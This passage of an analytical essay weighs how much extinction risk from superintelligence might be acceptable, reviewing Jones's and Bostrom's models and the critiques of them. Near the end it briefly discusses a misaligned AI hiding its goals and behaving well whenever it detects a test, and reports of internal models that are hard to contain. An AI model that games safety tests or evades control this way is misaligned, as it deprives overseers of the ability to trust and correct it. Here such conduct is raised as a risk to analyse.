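In each row, v has to rise from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, v rises by the same amount as log c, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With curvature 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

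If the annual risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life, v, is already higher than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on, however curved the utility function is. But this result is sensitive to the estimate of v. In a later paper, Jones puts American consumption at about $56,000, which would lower v to about 4.5. A planner with logarithmic utility would then run the AI for about five years even at a 2 percent annual risk, with a total extinction risk of nearly 10 percent.

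Jones says that he made up the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent. The growth rate is also a guess, and a generous one. In *Chad Jones* (2025), the San Francisco Fed's transcript of one of his talks, he points out that American living standards have grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and computers didn't change that, perhaps because new ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI only kept growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise have stopped, that benefit would justify running it at an annual extinction risk of at most a third of a percent. Jones, however, leans towards thinking that AI will do more than this over the next 25 years.

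The model also compares AI-driven growth with no growth. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, the economist Tom Houlden (2024) adds 2 percent annual growth whenever the AI is off and spreads the risk over time. With near-logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run the AI drops from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31 to 14 percent.

We can see why from the stopping rule. With logarithmic utility and ordinary growth of g₀, the planner stops when

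v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ.

The right-hand side is now 8 instead of 10, because AI adds only eight percentage points to growth. The left-hand side has an extra term because survivors will get richer even without AI, so extinction is a greater loss. The discount rate no longer cancels out. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, the planner runs the AI for 15 years, but at 1 percent, v is already too high and the AI should stay off.

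### Why unlimited wealth is worth so little risk

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single one. Humanity either adopts AI for good, with an immediate chance of extinction, or never adopts it and keeps growing at 2 percent. The greatest acceptable risk is

1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI if humanity survives).

This is the break-even formula with extinction valued at zero and no background risk. Jones applies it to 10 percent growth and to a singularity, which here means that consumption immediately becomes infinite.

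| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

*Greatest acceptable one-time risk of extinction in the 2023 working paper*

Whether infinite consumption is worth a large risk depends on whether utility has an upper limit. Logarithmic utility has no limit, so a singularity would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū. With γ at 2, a year of life has a utility of 6 today and would have a utility of 7 with infinite consumption. If consumption would otherwise stay where it is, moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth will bring people closer to 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable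 risk to 7 percent at the discount rate Jones uses.

The upper limit, ū, may be too low. Houlden reports Philip Trammell's objection that new products change what money can buy. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago couldn't have bought antibiotics. If AI leads to goods we can't yet imagine, ū might rise over time, and growth would be worth more than the table implies.

### When AI also makes lives longer

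Halving the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At curvature 2, this raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. Almost all of the increase comes from longer lives alone. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, the acceptable risk would still be about 26 percent.

Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units". A fourth television adds little to a comfortable life, but an extra decade of that life is worth about as much as the decade before it. So an upper limit on the value of wealth does not limit the value of longevity. Bostrom's life-year calculation also relies on extra years of life keeping their value.

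### Discounting and people not yet born

Caring more about the future makes the planner accept less risk if AI brings only wealth, but more if AI also halves mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for a singularity at curvature 2 falls from 7 to 3 percent with wealth alone, but rises from 30 to 91 percent when mortality is also halved.

This result depends on how the working paper counts people. At every date, the planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive, including people born after the decision, as the total view does. Births are a fixed share of the population, so if the death rate halves, the population permanently grows half a percentage point faster each year. After a thousand years, there are about 150 times as many people as there would otherwise have been. These extra people make up most of the total if the planner discounts the future very little,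 but add almost nothing to it if the planner discounts heavily.

If the planner counted only people now alive, without discounting, the same singularity with halved mortality would still justify an extinction risk of about 52 percent. The increase from 52 to 91 percent comes from counting people who would exist only because the population grew faster. Anyone who accepts neutrality has no reason to count their existence as a benefit.

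Jones doesn't think the assumption about births is important. In another of his examples, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would then accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. This supports his point that longer lives can justify large risks, but the limit is well below 91 percent.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the forum author harsimony (2024), tests the population assumption more directly. In it, AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, which raises the acceptable risk to 52 percent. The acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth, so a large enough baby boom would justify certain extinction. If the planner is risk-averse about the number of people, the acceptable risk falls from 52 percent to 36 percent in one version and 8 percent in another. The 36 percent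 figure is hard to interpret because that version uses the logarithm of the population and sets today's population at 1, whose logarithm is zero, the same value as extinction.

Jones's revised model does not produce the 91 percent figure. As Houlden explains, it uses one discount rate for each person's own future and another for later generations. Suppose people discount their own future at 1 percent a year. With 1 percent mortality, a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years. With 0.5 percent mortality it is worth about 67, so the longer life justifies a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent. Every later generation gains in the same proportion, so the weight the planner gives them does not change this result.

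*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), a set of slides, summarises the published results. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable extinction risk is 33 percent. At curvature 2 or 3, it is 2 percent or less if AI brings only growth and about 25 percent if AI also halves mortality, even if later generations count fully.

The 25 percent figure depends on the assumption that humanity must get longer lives from AI now or never get them. If safer AI or ordinary medicine would bring the same improvement one generation later, only one generation would gain from taking the risk, but every generation would lose from extinction. With a thousand generations to come and no discounting between them, the acceptable risk would be 0.025 percent. Jones says it may be best to delay AI while delay can make it safer, and to use calculations like his once the risk can't go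 any lower.

### Is a 10 percent chance of extinction as bad as 10 percent of people dying?

Jones points out that, in his model, a 10 percent chance of human extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of death either way. He adds that many people instinctively see the two as different, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

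A 10 percent chance of extinction and the certain death of a tenth of the population both mean about 820 million expected deaths. They are equally bad for the planner only because the population in the model never recovers. If a tenth of the people die, the population stays a tenth smaller than it would have been at every later date, so humanity loses a tenth of its future welfare. This equals the expected loss from a 10 percent chance of extinction.

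Real populations can recover. Suppose the population would otherwise have stayed constant, the survivors make up the shortfall steadily over 50 years, and the planner discounts the future at 1 percent a year. The deaths then reduce future welfare by about 2 percent, while the extinction gamble still reduces expected future welfare by 10 percent. A lower discount rate widens the difference, which would be immense over the billion years in Parfit's comparison.

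Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, also separate the risk of individual death from the risk of extinction. They find that people can hedge, partly or fully, against their own deaths by having children, but have no comparable hedge against extinction. They also find that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to prevent it.

Someone who cares only about people now alive could still agree with Jones, or even prefer the extinction gamble. If each member of a family of four has an independent 10 percent chance of dying, there is about a 34 percent chance that the family loses someone. In the extinction gamble, there is a 10 percent chance that they all die together, leaving nobody to grieve. Most people who share the instinct Jones describes are probably thinking about both the deaths and what else would end with humanity.

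### Whose attitude to risk?

Whether growth could justify a 4 percent or a 33 percent risk depends on the curvature of the value function, which describes preferences that differ from person to person. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

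The acceptable risk also depends on income. At curvature 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, so 10 percent growth would justify an annual extinction risk of up to 4 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average should refuse any risk above about 0.8 percent. Since everyone faces the same risk of extinction, no single level will suit them both.

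### Pausing, and paying for safety

Houlden also looks at a six-month pause that permanently lowers the AI's annual extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The AI brings 30 percent annual growth, so waiting means forgoing a lot of growth. The pause improves welfare only when curvature is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by about 3 percent, while in some others it lowers it by about 0.4 percent. Houlden also calculated the ideal length of a pause, but in 2025 he reported an error in that code. The corrected results favour a pause in some cases that the original got wrong.

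Governments can also try to make AI safer without delaying it. Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on reducing its extinction risk. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 for each person, which is more than annual output per person.

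In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's output would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If the planner also counts one later generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5 percent of output a year.

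Jones then varies the inputs in 10 million simulations. The best policy spends an average of about 8 percent of output a year to reduce the risk. It spends at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and nothing in a third of them, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

The same high value of life can justify both this spending and accepting a 25 percent risk of extinction in exchange for longer lives. A planner who would accept that risk if there were no safer way to double life expectancy should still spend a great deal to reduce it.

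## How much extinction risk longer lives could justify for people now alive

Jones's planner would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction to double everyone's life expectancy. In his working paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom starts by assuming a far larger gain, with success making the average remaining life 35 times as long. He leaves out economic growth and everyone not yet born. He had planned a second analysis for humanity as a whole, but he explains in the preface to the forum version that he set it aside for future work that "might never get done".

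### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares our choice about building superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. Without it, the patient can expect a few more months, with a danger that grows daily. The operation might kill them immediately, but if it works they gain many healthy years. They also have to decide when to have it, because a better surgeon may become available later but their heart might fail first. Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is the wrong comparison because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die.

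The comparison with a risky operation fits well for someone who is old or very ill and cares only about their own survival. It fits less well for other people. Most people now alive are not close to death, and a failed operation kills only the patient, whereas extinction would kill everyone else too and prevent future generations from being born. One commenter on the forum version thought the paper should have said this prominently.

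### What the 97 percent figure means

The 1,400-year figure is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 percent a year. If that rate never rose, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

The 97 percent figure means only that a 1-in-35 chance of such a long life would keep average life expectancy at 40 years. It isn't an estimate of the danger. It also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it can't show that launching now is better than launching in ten years. When a commenter read 97 percent as an acceptable level of risk, Bostrom replied that this reading would be highly misleading, because the simple model ignores so much. The paper calls it "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the forum version calls this only "plausible".

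An average also doesn't show how the gains are distributed. One commenter imagined superintelligence giving 1,400 years to the world's 3,000 or so billionaires and nothing to anyone else. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and the break-even risk would be roughly 1 in 80,000. If a tenth of all people got the 1,400 years, the break-even risk would be 77 percent, but the other nine tenths would bear that risk and gain nothing.

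### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, people can postpone the launch while researchers make it safer. Each person faces a death rate of m₀ a year before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀, and this risk falls at a continuous rate r. If the launch comes after t years, the expected number of remaining years is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

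The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest when the delay is

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Waiting another year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is only about 1.25 points and waiting is better. Once the risk has fallen to 10 percent, waiting another year lowers it by 1 point and the loss is 2.25 points, so launching is better.

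The risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), whatever the risk was at the start. This table uses Bostrom's death rates, 1/40 before the launch and 1/1,400 after it:

| Annual fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk is 5% today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
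| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter who recalculated it found the mistake.)

A long wait makes the most sense at intermediate rates of progress, because very fast progress makes it unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless unless the risk is extreme.

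The launch rule is almost the same as the one in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, where humanity should deploy once the risk falls to h/(h + λ). The two models differ in the danger of waiting. For humanity, it is the chance that some other disaster causes extinction, perhaps 0.1 percent a year. If deployment gets 10 percent safer each year, the acceptable risk is then 1 percent. For an individual, the danger is dying from any cause, which Bostrom puts at 2.5 percent a year, and the acceptable risk is nearly 19 percent.

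But an annual death rate of 2.5 percent is too high for the next few years. It would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, whereas Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day gives 62 million, or about 0.8 percent of the population. The two differ because he gives everyone the same constant death rate, while real people mostly die late in life. If the rate stayed at 0.8 percent, the best delay for a 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent annual progress would be about 11 years instead of eight months. The best delay for people now alive lies somewhere in between, since their death rate will rise as they get older. The case for launching within months therefore depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that the death rate is 2.5 percent from the start.

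People following this model would not put off the launch for ever, because the risk keeps falling while the level of risk at which they should launch stays the same. One commenter had worried that they would, since the average person alive next year will also have about 40 years left. Bostrom does describe a realistic version of this problem. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to benefit from waiting, each new group may find its own reason to delay.

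### How much depends on radical life extension?

Superintelligence might cure many diseases without stopping ageing. Bostrom considers a case where success gives people 60 more years of life instead of 40. The break-even risk is then 33 percent, or 67 percent if all 60 years are also twice as good. His formulas give the following results for other lifespans. The middle column discounts future years at 3 percent a year, and the last assumes an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, without discounting.

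| Remaining life expectancy after success | Break-even risk, launching now or never | The same with discounting | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 years | 11% | 5% | 21 years |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% | 11 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 27% | 5 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 36% | 2.5 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% | 8 months |

For people now alive, even modest life extension would justify a large risk if the only options were launching now or never. The case for hurrying is much weaker without radical life extension, because people who die during the wait would lose much less.

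The 1,400-year life expectancy also depends on humanity facing no risk of extinction after a successful launch. If a risk of 0.1 percent a year remained, life expectancy would be only 583 years, though the break-even risk would still be 93 percent.

### Could medicine save the same people?

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument that we must gamble on superintelligence to save the dying. They say superintelligence "kills exactly the same people" who would die during a delay. They think the sick have better chances with gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI designed for narrow medical tasks. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die until doctors could revive them.

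Their first point is mainly about probability. If a launch is 99 percent likely to kill everyone and researchers can't make it safer, the best policy in Bostrom's simplest timing model is never to launch. They could accept his model and still disagree with him about what to do, because their estimates of the risk are very different from his.

The point about medicine matters even to someone who expects a much lower risk. Suppose each person has a one-in-five chance of reaching 1,400 years without superintelligence, through ordinary medicine or later revival, and otherwise gets 40 years. The cautious path then gives an average of 312 years, and the break-even risk falls from 97 to 78 percent. If the chance is one in two, the break-even risk falls to 49 percent.

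Bostrom accepts that such progress would justify a longer wait. He says that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, since most of us could expect to be alive then. A commenter objected that he examines the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely this medical progress is. The criticism is fair, because he admits that such progress could change the answer considerably.

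Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom's reasoning also supports brain preservation, which offers a small chance of a very long life without endangering anyone else. Bostrom replied that there is at least a somewhat decent chance that present methods already work, but that hardly anyone uses them and the social obstacles are formidable. He said that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. This would be a reason to pause as late as possible, when the most capable medical tools exist.

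### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom next adds three complications, one at a time. In his main version, people discount the future at 3 percent a year, so a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year of life today. Life after a successful launch is twice as good. People are also averse to risking the life they have, which he represents with the family of utility functions that Jones uses, applied to the total amount of life instead of consumption.

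| Assumptions | Break-even risk, launching now or never | Best delay if risk is 20% today | Best delay if risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discounting added | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Risk aversion also added | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

*Delays assume that the risk falls by 10 percent a year*

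Discounting makes the largest difference to the break-even risk. At 3 percent a year, 40 expected years have a present value of 18 years and 1,400 have a present value of about 33, so success less than doubles the value of a life. An endless life would be worth hardly more than one of 1,400 years. Discounting can also lead to absurd results. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is 142 years, by which time nearly everyone the model is meant to benefit would be dead.

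Better lives after the launch favour launching sooner, but with discounting and 10 percent annual progress, people should still wait if the risk is above 34 percent, even if success would be infinitely good. Waiting makes them more likely to reach the good life at all, which matters more than starting it early. If life after the launch is no better than life now, a higher discount rate favours waiting, because the extra centuries of life are far away. A higher rate favours launching sooner if life afterwards is much better, because the improvement starts straight away.

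The risk aversion in the table is mild. Bostrom takes it from health economics research on how people value different lengths of life. Someone with this level of risk aversion would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life expectancy. Bostrom says few people would accept a 50 percent chance.

Going from 40 to 1,400 years means doubling life expectancy about five times, so we can work out what more cautious people would accept without discounting:

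| Largest risk of death accepted to double remaining life | Largest risk accepted to go from 40 to 1,400 years |
|---|---|
| 50% (no risk aversion) | 97% |
| 40% (Bostrom's main setting) | 93% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 5% |

The right-hand column assumes that people have the same attitude to each doubling, which they may not. Still, anyone can ask themselves what risk they would take to double the life they have left, and the result depends enormously on their answer. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström expects that the average person would reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. That is only a guess, but if it's right, most people are far more cautious than Bostrom's model allows.

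### The old, the young and the worse off

The best launch date for a person depends on their death rate. If safety again improves by 10 percent a year and only length of life counts, the formula implies that someone with a 6 percent chance of dying each year, roughly that of an 80-year-old, should want to launch once the risk is below about 36 percent. A typical 50-year-old, whose chance is about 0.5 percent, should want to wait until the risk is below 4 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that a successful launch would bring, so they have no reason to launch until they begin to age.

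Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and sick can't wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but he notes that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because he identifies the worse off by how they would fare without superintelligence. If a launch fails, the children it kills will have had the shortest lives. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off could therefore want a later launch.

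Bostrom also considers the view that years after about 70 add little to a life. This would favour much longer delays, since most of the benefit of longer lives would disappear and the young would have the most to lose. He rejects it because superintelligence might remove the illness and loneliness that old age now usually brings. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it doesn't show whether a nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as a thirtieth.

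### People who care about what comes after them

Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out both future generations and what people now alive want for them. A commenter on the forum version made a similar complaint, saying that ordinary people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and the world to be one they can understand.

Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He thinks these roughly cancel out. He said AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and that most technology is already a mystery to most people. He agreed that many people don't want the world to end, but said this belonged to the analysis he had set aside.

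The reply about families works only for people who already exist. A wish for humanity to continue has no equivalent on the other side, and leaving it out changes the result considerably. One commenter reran the first timing model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and 10 percent annual progress, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction would fall from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. A small sacrifice allows a much longer and safer delay because life expectancy changes slowly with delay near its maximum.

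Adding V, the separate value of humanity's survival, to the timing model gives a similar result. If V is 1,400 years for each person now alive, the best delay in the same example is about seven years. If V is 12,200 years, the best delay is about 26 years, provided that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime.

Another commenter argued that the purely personal calculation would have led earlier generations to disaster. Suppose people in 1900 had known of an experiment with a 1-in-20 chance of ending ageing and a 19-in-20 chance of killing everyone. If only their life expectancy mattered, they should have run it, and we would probably never have existed. Bostrom answered that governments care little about people in the far future, or even about people in other countries, so counting only existing people is closer to ordinary politics than counting everyone who might ever live. The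 commenter replied that governments plan for nuclear waste hundreds of years ahead. Bostrom said they spend far more on the present population.

Governments could give future people some weight, but much less than present people. Even modest concern for the future lengthens the best delay from months to years, so Bostrom's shortest delays are a poor guide to what most people would want.

### Would it matter if only most people died?

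In a footnote, Bostrom says we can also treat the risk as the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A commenter objected that this makes the 97 percent result look monstrous. Killing 97 percent of people to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years of life would produce the same average life expectancy as the gamble with a 97 percent risk of extinction, yet almost everyone would call it mass murder. The commenter added that anyone who cares at all about later generations should think the gamble is even worse than the killing, because the 3 percent who survived the killing could have descendants.

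Bostrom answered that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. He also pointed out that a lottery gives people equal chances but leaves them with very unequal lives. Both replies explain why someone might object more to the killing than to the gamble, but they rely on considerations that average life expectancy leaves out. They therefore support the commenter's main point that we can't use the average to decide which risks are acceptable.

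Bostrom adds that the acceptable chance of a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers didn't intend, could be even higher than the acceptable chance of extinction, because such a system might not kill everyone. Another commenter warned that survivors could live in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Even a small chance of that outcome could outweigh the benefits, as in the earlier calculation with a third branch.

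### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The calculations so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest just after they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study it and use it to help with their research. He therefore separates the time before such a system exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

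In his main scenarios, the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year before the capability exists. It then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about three and a half months and 25 percent a year for another year, after which the decline slows again. The two fast periods remove almost half the risk. In one of these scenarios, if the capability already exists and the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the fast decline ends. If the risk starts at 80 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years, and people should then launch even though the remaining risk is about 32 percent.

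He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then slowing down before deployment. The advice to move quickly depends on the pause happening. Suppose the risk today is 20 percent, the capability would normally take five years, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then.

| When the capability arrives | Risk with no pause | Risk with a 1.3-year pause |
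|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 20% | 10.5% |
| In five years | 15.5% | 8.1% |

In Bostrom's model, the best option is to get the capability immediately and then pause. Compared with getting it five years later and pausing just as long, this adds 2.4 percentage points of risk but saves the roughly 4 percent of people who would have died in those five years. If competition then prevents the pause, humanity faces a 20 percent risk. The fast rates of safety progress are also assumptions, since nobody has yet measured them at that stage.

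The best length for a pause also depends on conditions during it. If weaker AI systems had helped people make new bioweapons, waiting would be more dangerous, and the best pause would usually be shorter. If medicine had already brought the death rate down to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause for a 50 percent risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate, and to about 15 years at 1.5 percent.

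### Safety tests

Bostrom's last model adds tests to help people decide when to launch. People don't know how dangerous the system is and consider seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely. Researchers test the system each time they remove another fifth of the remaining risk, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk at that point. People launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

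When the capability already exists and progress later slows to 5 percent a year, testing raises the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another scenario, testing leads people to launch about two years earlier, at a slightly higher risk. The benefits are small partly because a single pass hardly distinguishes a system with a 10 percent risk from one with a 20 percent risk. The first passes nine times out of ten and the second eight.

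Real tests could be worse than this. Häggström, criticising Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, warns that a misaligned superintelligence might recognise its situation and hide its goals. If it behaved well whenever it detected a test, it would always pass, and people following Bostrom's policy would launch it early.

### Pausing with dangerous models in the laboratory

Some AI companies may already face a version of this choice. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...* that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access,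 or stop training more powerful models.

Keeping a powerful model inside the company resembles the pause that Bostrom recommends, although the reports don't establish that these models could become superintelligent. It is a real pause only if the company uses the time for safety. If it uses the model to build a stronger one, it is still developing AI at full speed.

The reports also challenge the model's assumption that a system can't cause a catastrophe until people launch it. Faisal writes that the most advanced models have become difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even during internal tests, and that researchers have found no reliable technical solution. Suppose a 1.3-year pause would lower the launch risk from 20 to 10.5 percent, but keeping the system in the laboratory carries a 5 percent annual risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The total risk is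 then about 16 percent, so the pause helps much less. If the laboratory risk is 10 percent a year, the total is about 22 percent, and pausing is more dangerous than launching immediately. In that case, people would have good reason to develop such a system more slowly and do more of the safety work before it exists.

Bostrom warns that pauses can also fail for political reasons. If one comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A government ban that exempts the military could move research into secret programmes. If computers keep improving during a ban, AI might advance dangerously fast when it ends. A commenter replied that several of these examples describe pauses that didn't really happen, so they aren't arguments against an effective pause.

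He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. A pause that long might cover the first and fastest period of safety progress, which lasts about three and a half months in his model, but probably not the year that follows. A longer pause would require the leading companies to stop together.

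## Whether an expected-value calculation may settle the choice for everyone

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, which a patient can refuse. A company that launched a superintelligence would be imposing the risk on eight billion people after asking hardly any of them. Even if the calculation favours the gamble, we still have to ask whether a developer may act on it. Bostrom has said that the patient in his comparison presumably makes the final decision, and that we can work out which choice serves people's interests without saying who ought to choose.

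### Gambling with other people's lives

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives as a canal bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this to OpenAI's then-upcoming decision about releasing GPT-5. He notes three differences, all of which he thinks strengthen the developer's duty to hold back: nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, the stakes are vastly greater, and the developer, unlike the taxi driver, does not ask the people it puts at risk.

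The difference in stakes doesn't clearly support that conclusion, because the possible benefits are greater too. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, many people would tell the driver to jump, but the passengers should still be the ones to decide.

The closest precedent Häggström gives is the first nuclear test. Three physicists on the Manhattan Project examined whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work highly desirable. The people in charge went ahead with the test in July 1945 without knowing, as we now do, that the atmosphere couldn't catch fire.

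Doctors need a patient's informed consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, explains why this rule is hard to extend to projects that affect everyone. If each person has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead. Without a veto, individuals can't opt out, so it is wrong to speak of informed consent. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his later reply to Bostrom, he says a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. That would still leave out children, who have the most years to lose, and everyone not yet born.

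Showing that the gamble improves each person's prospects doesn't seem enough to let a developer skip the vote. On Bostrom's simplest figures, accepting a 10 percent risk of death in return for 1,400 years of life would greatly improve almost everyone's prospects. But people might refuse it in the same way that a competent patient may refuse an operation that would be good for them. Häggström regards overriding people's actual preferences here as a kind of paternalism that he doesn't favour.

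Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that imposing a risk of death can't be wrong in itself, because we do it whenever we drive to work or give someone the flu. Häggström would agree that some risks are too small to matter. He wouldn't object to an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, since crossing a street is probably more likely to end it. But driving is acceptable partly because nearly everyone gains from living in a world with cars, the risk to each person is small, and voters can change the rules of the road. Launching an AI model with a 10 percent risk of extinction might benefit nearly everyone in expectation, but the risk isn't small, and at present no voter has a say in it.

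A more difficult reply is that waiting also kills people without their consent. If superintelligence could have saved the people who die during a pause, they could complain that nobody asked them either. Someone who declines to build a cure doesn't usually wrong the people it would have saved, or at least not as a killer would. A ban goes further, because it stops other people from building one. Drug regulators interfere in a similar way when they keep untested medicines off the market, and some patients argue for a right to try them. Their best argument is that only they would bear the risk, which isn't true of superintelligence.

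Still, the reply shows that neither choice has everyone's consent. A rule that gave each person a veto would forbid both launching and waiting, so people need some procedure whose results they can accept even when they lose. Under any such procedure, waiting has one advantage, though not for those who die in the meantime. Voters can change their minds the following year, whereas nobody could reverse an extinction caused by launching.

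### What the polls measure

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys for Our World in Data and finds more negative than positive views of AI in every one. He also cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

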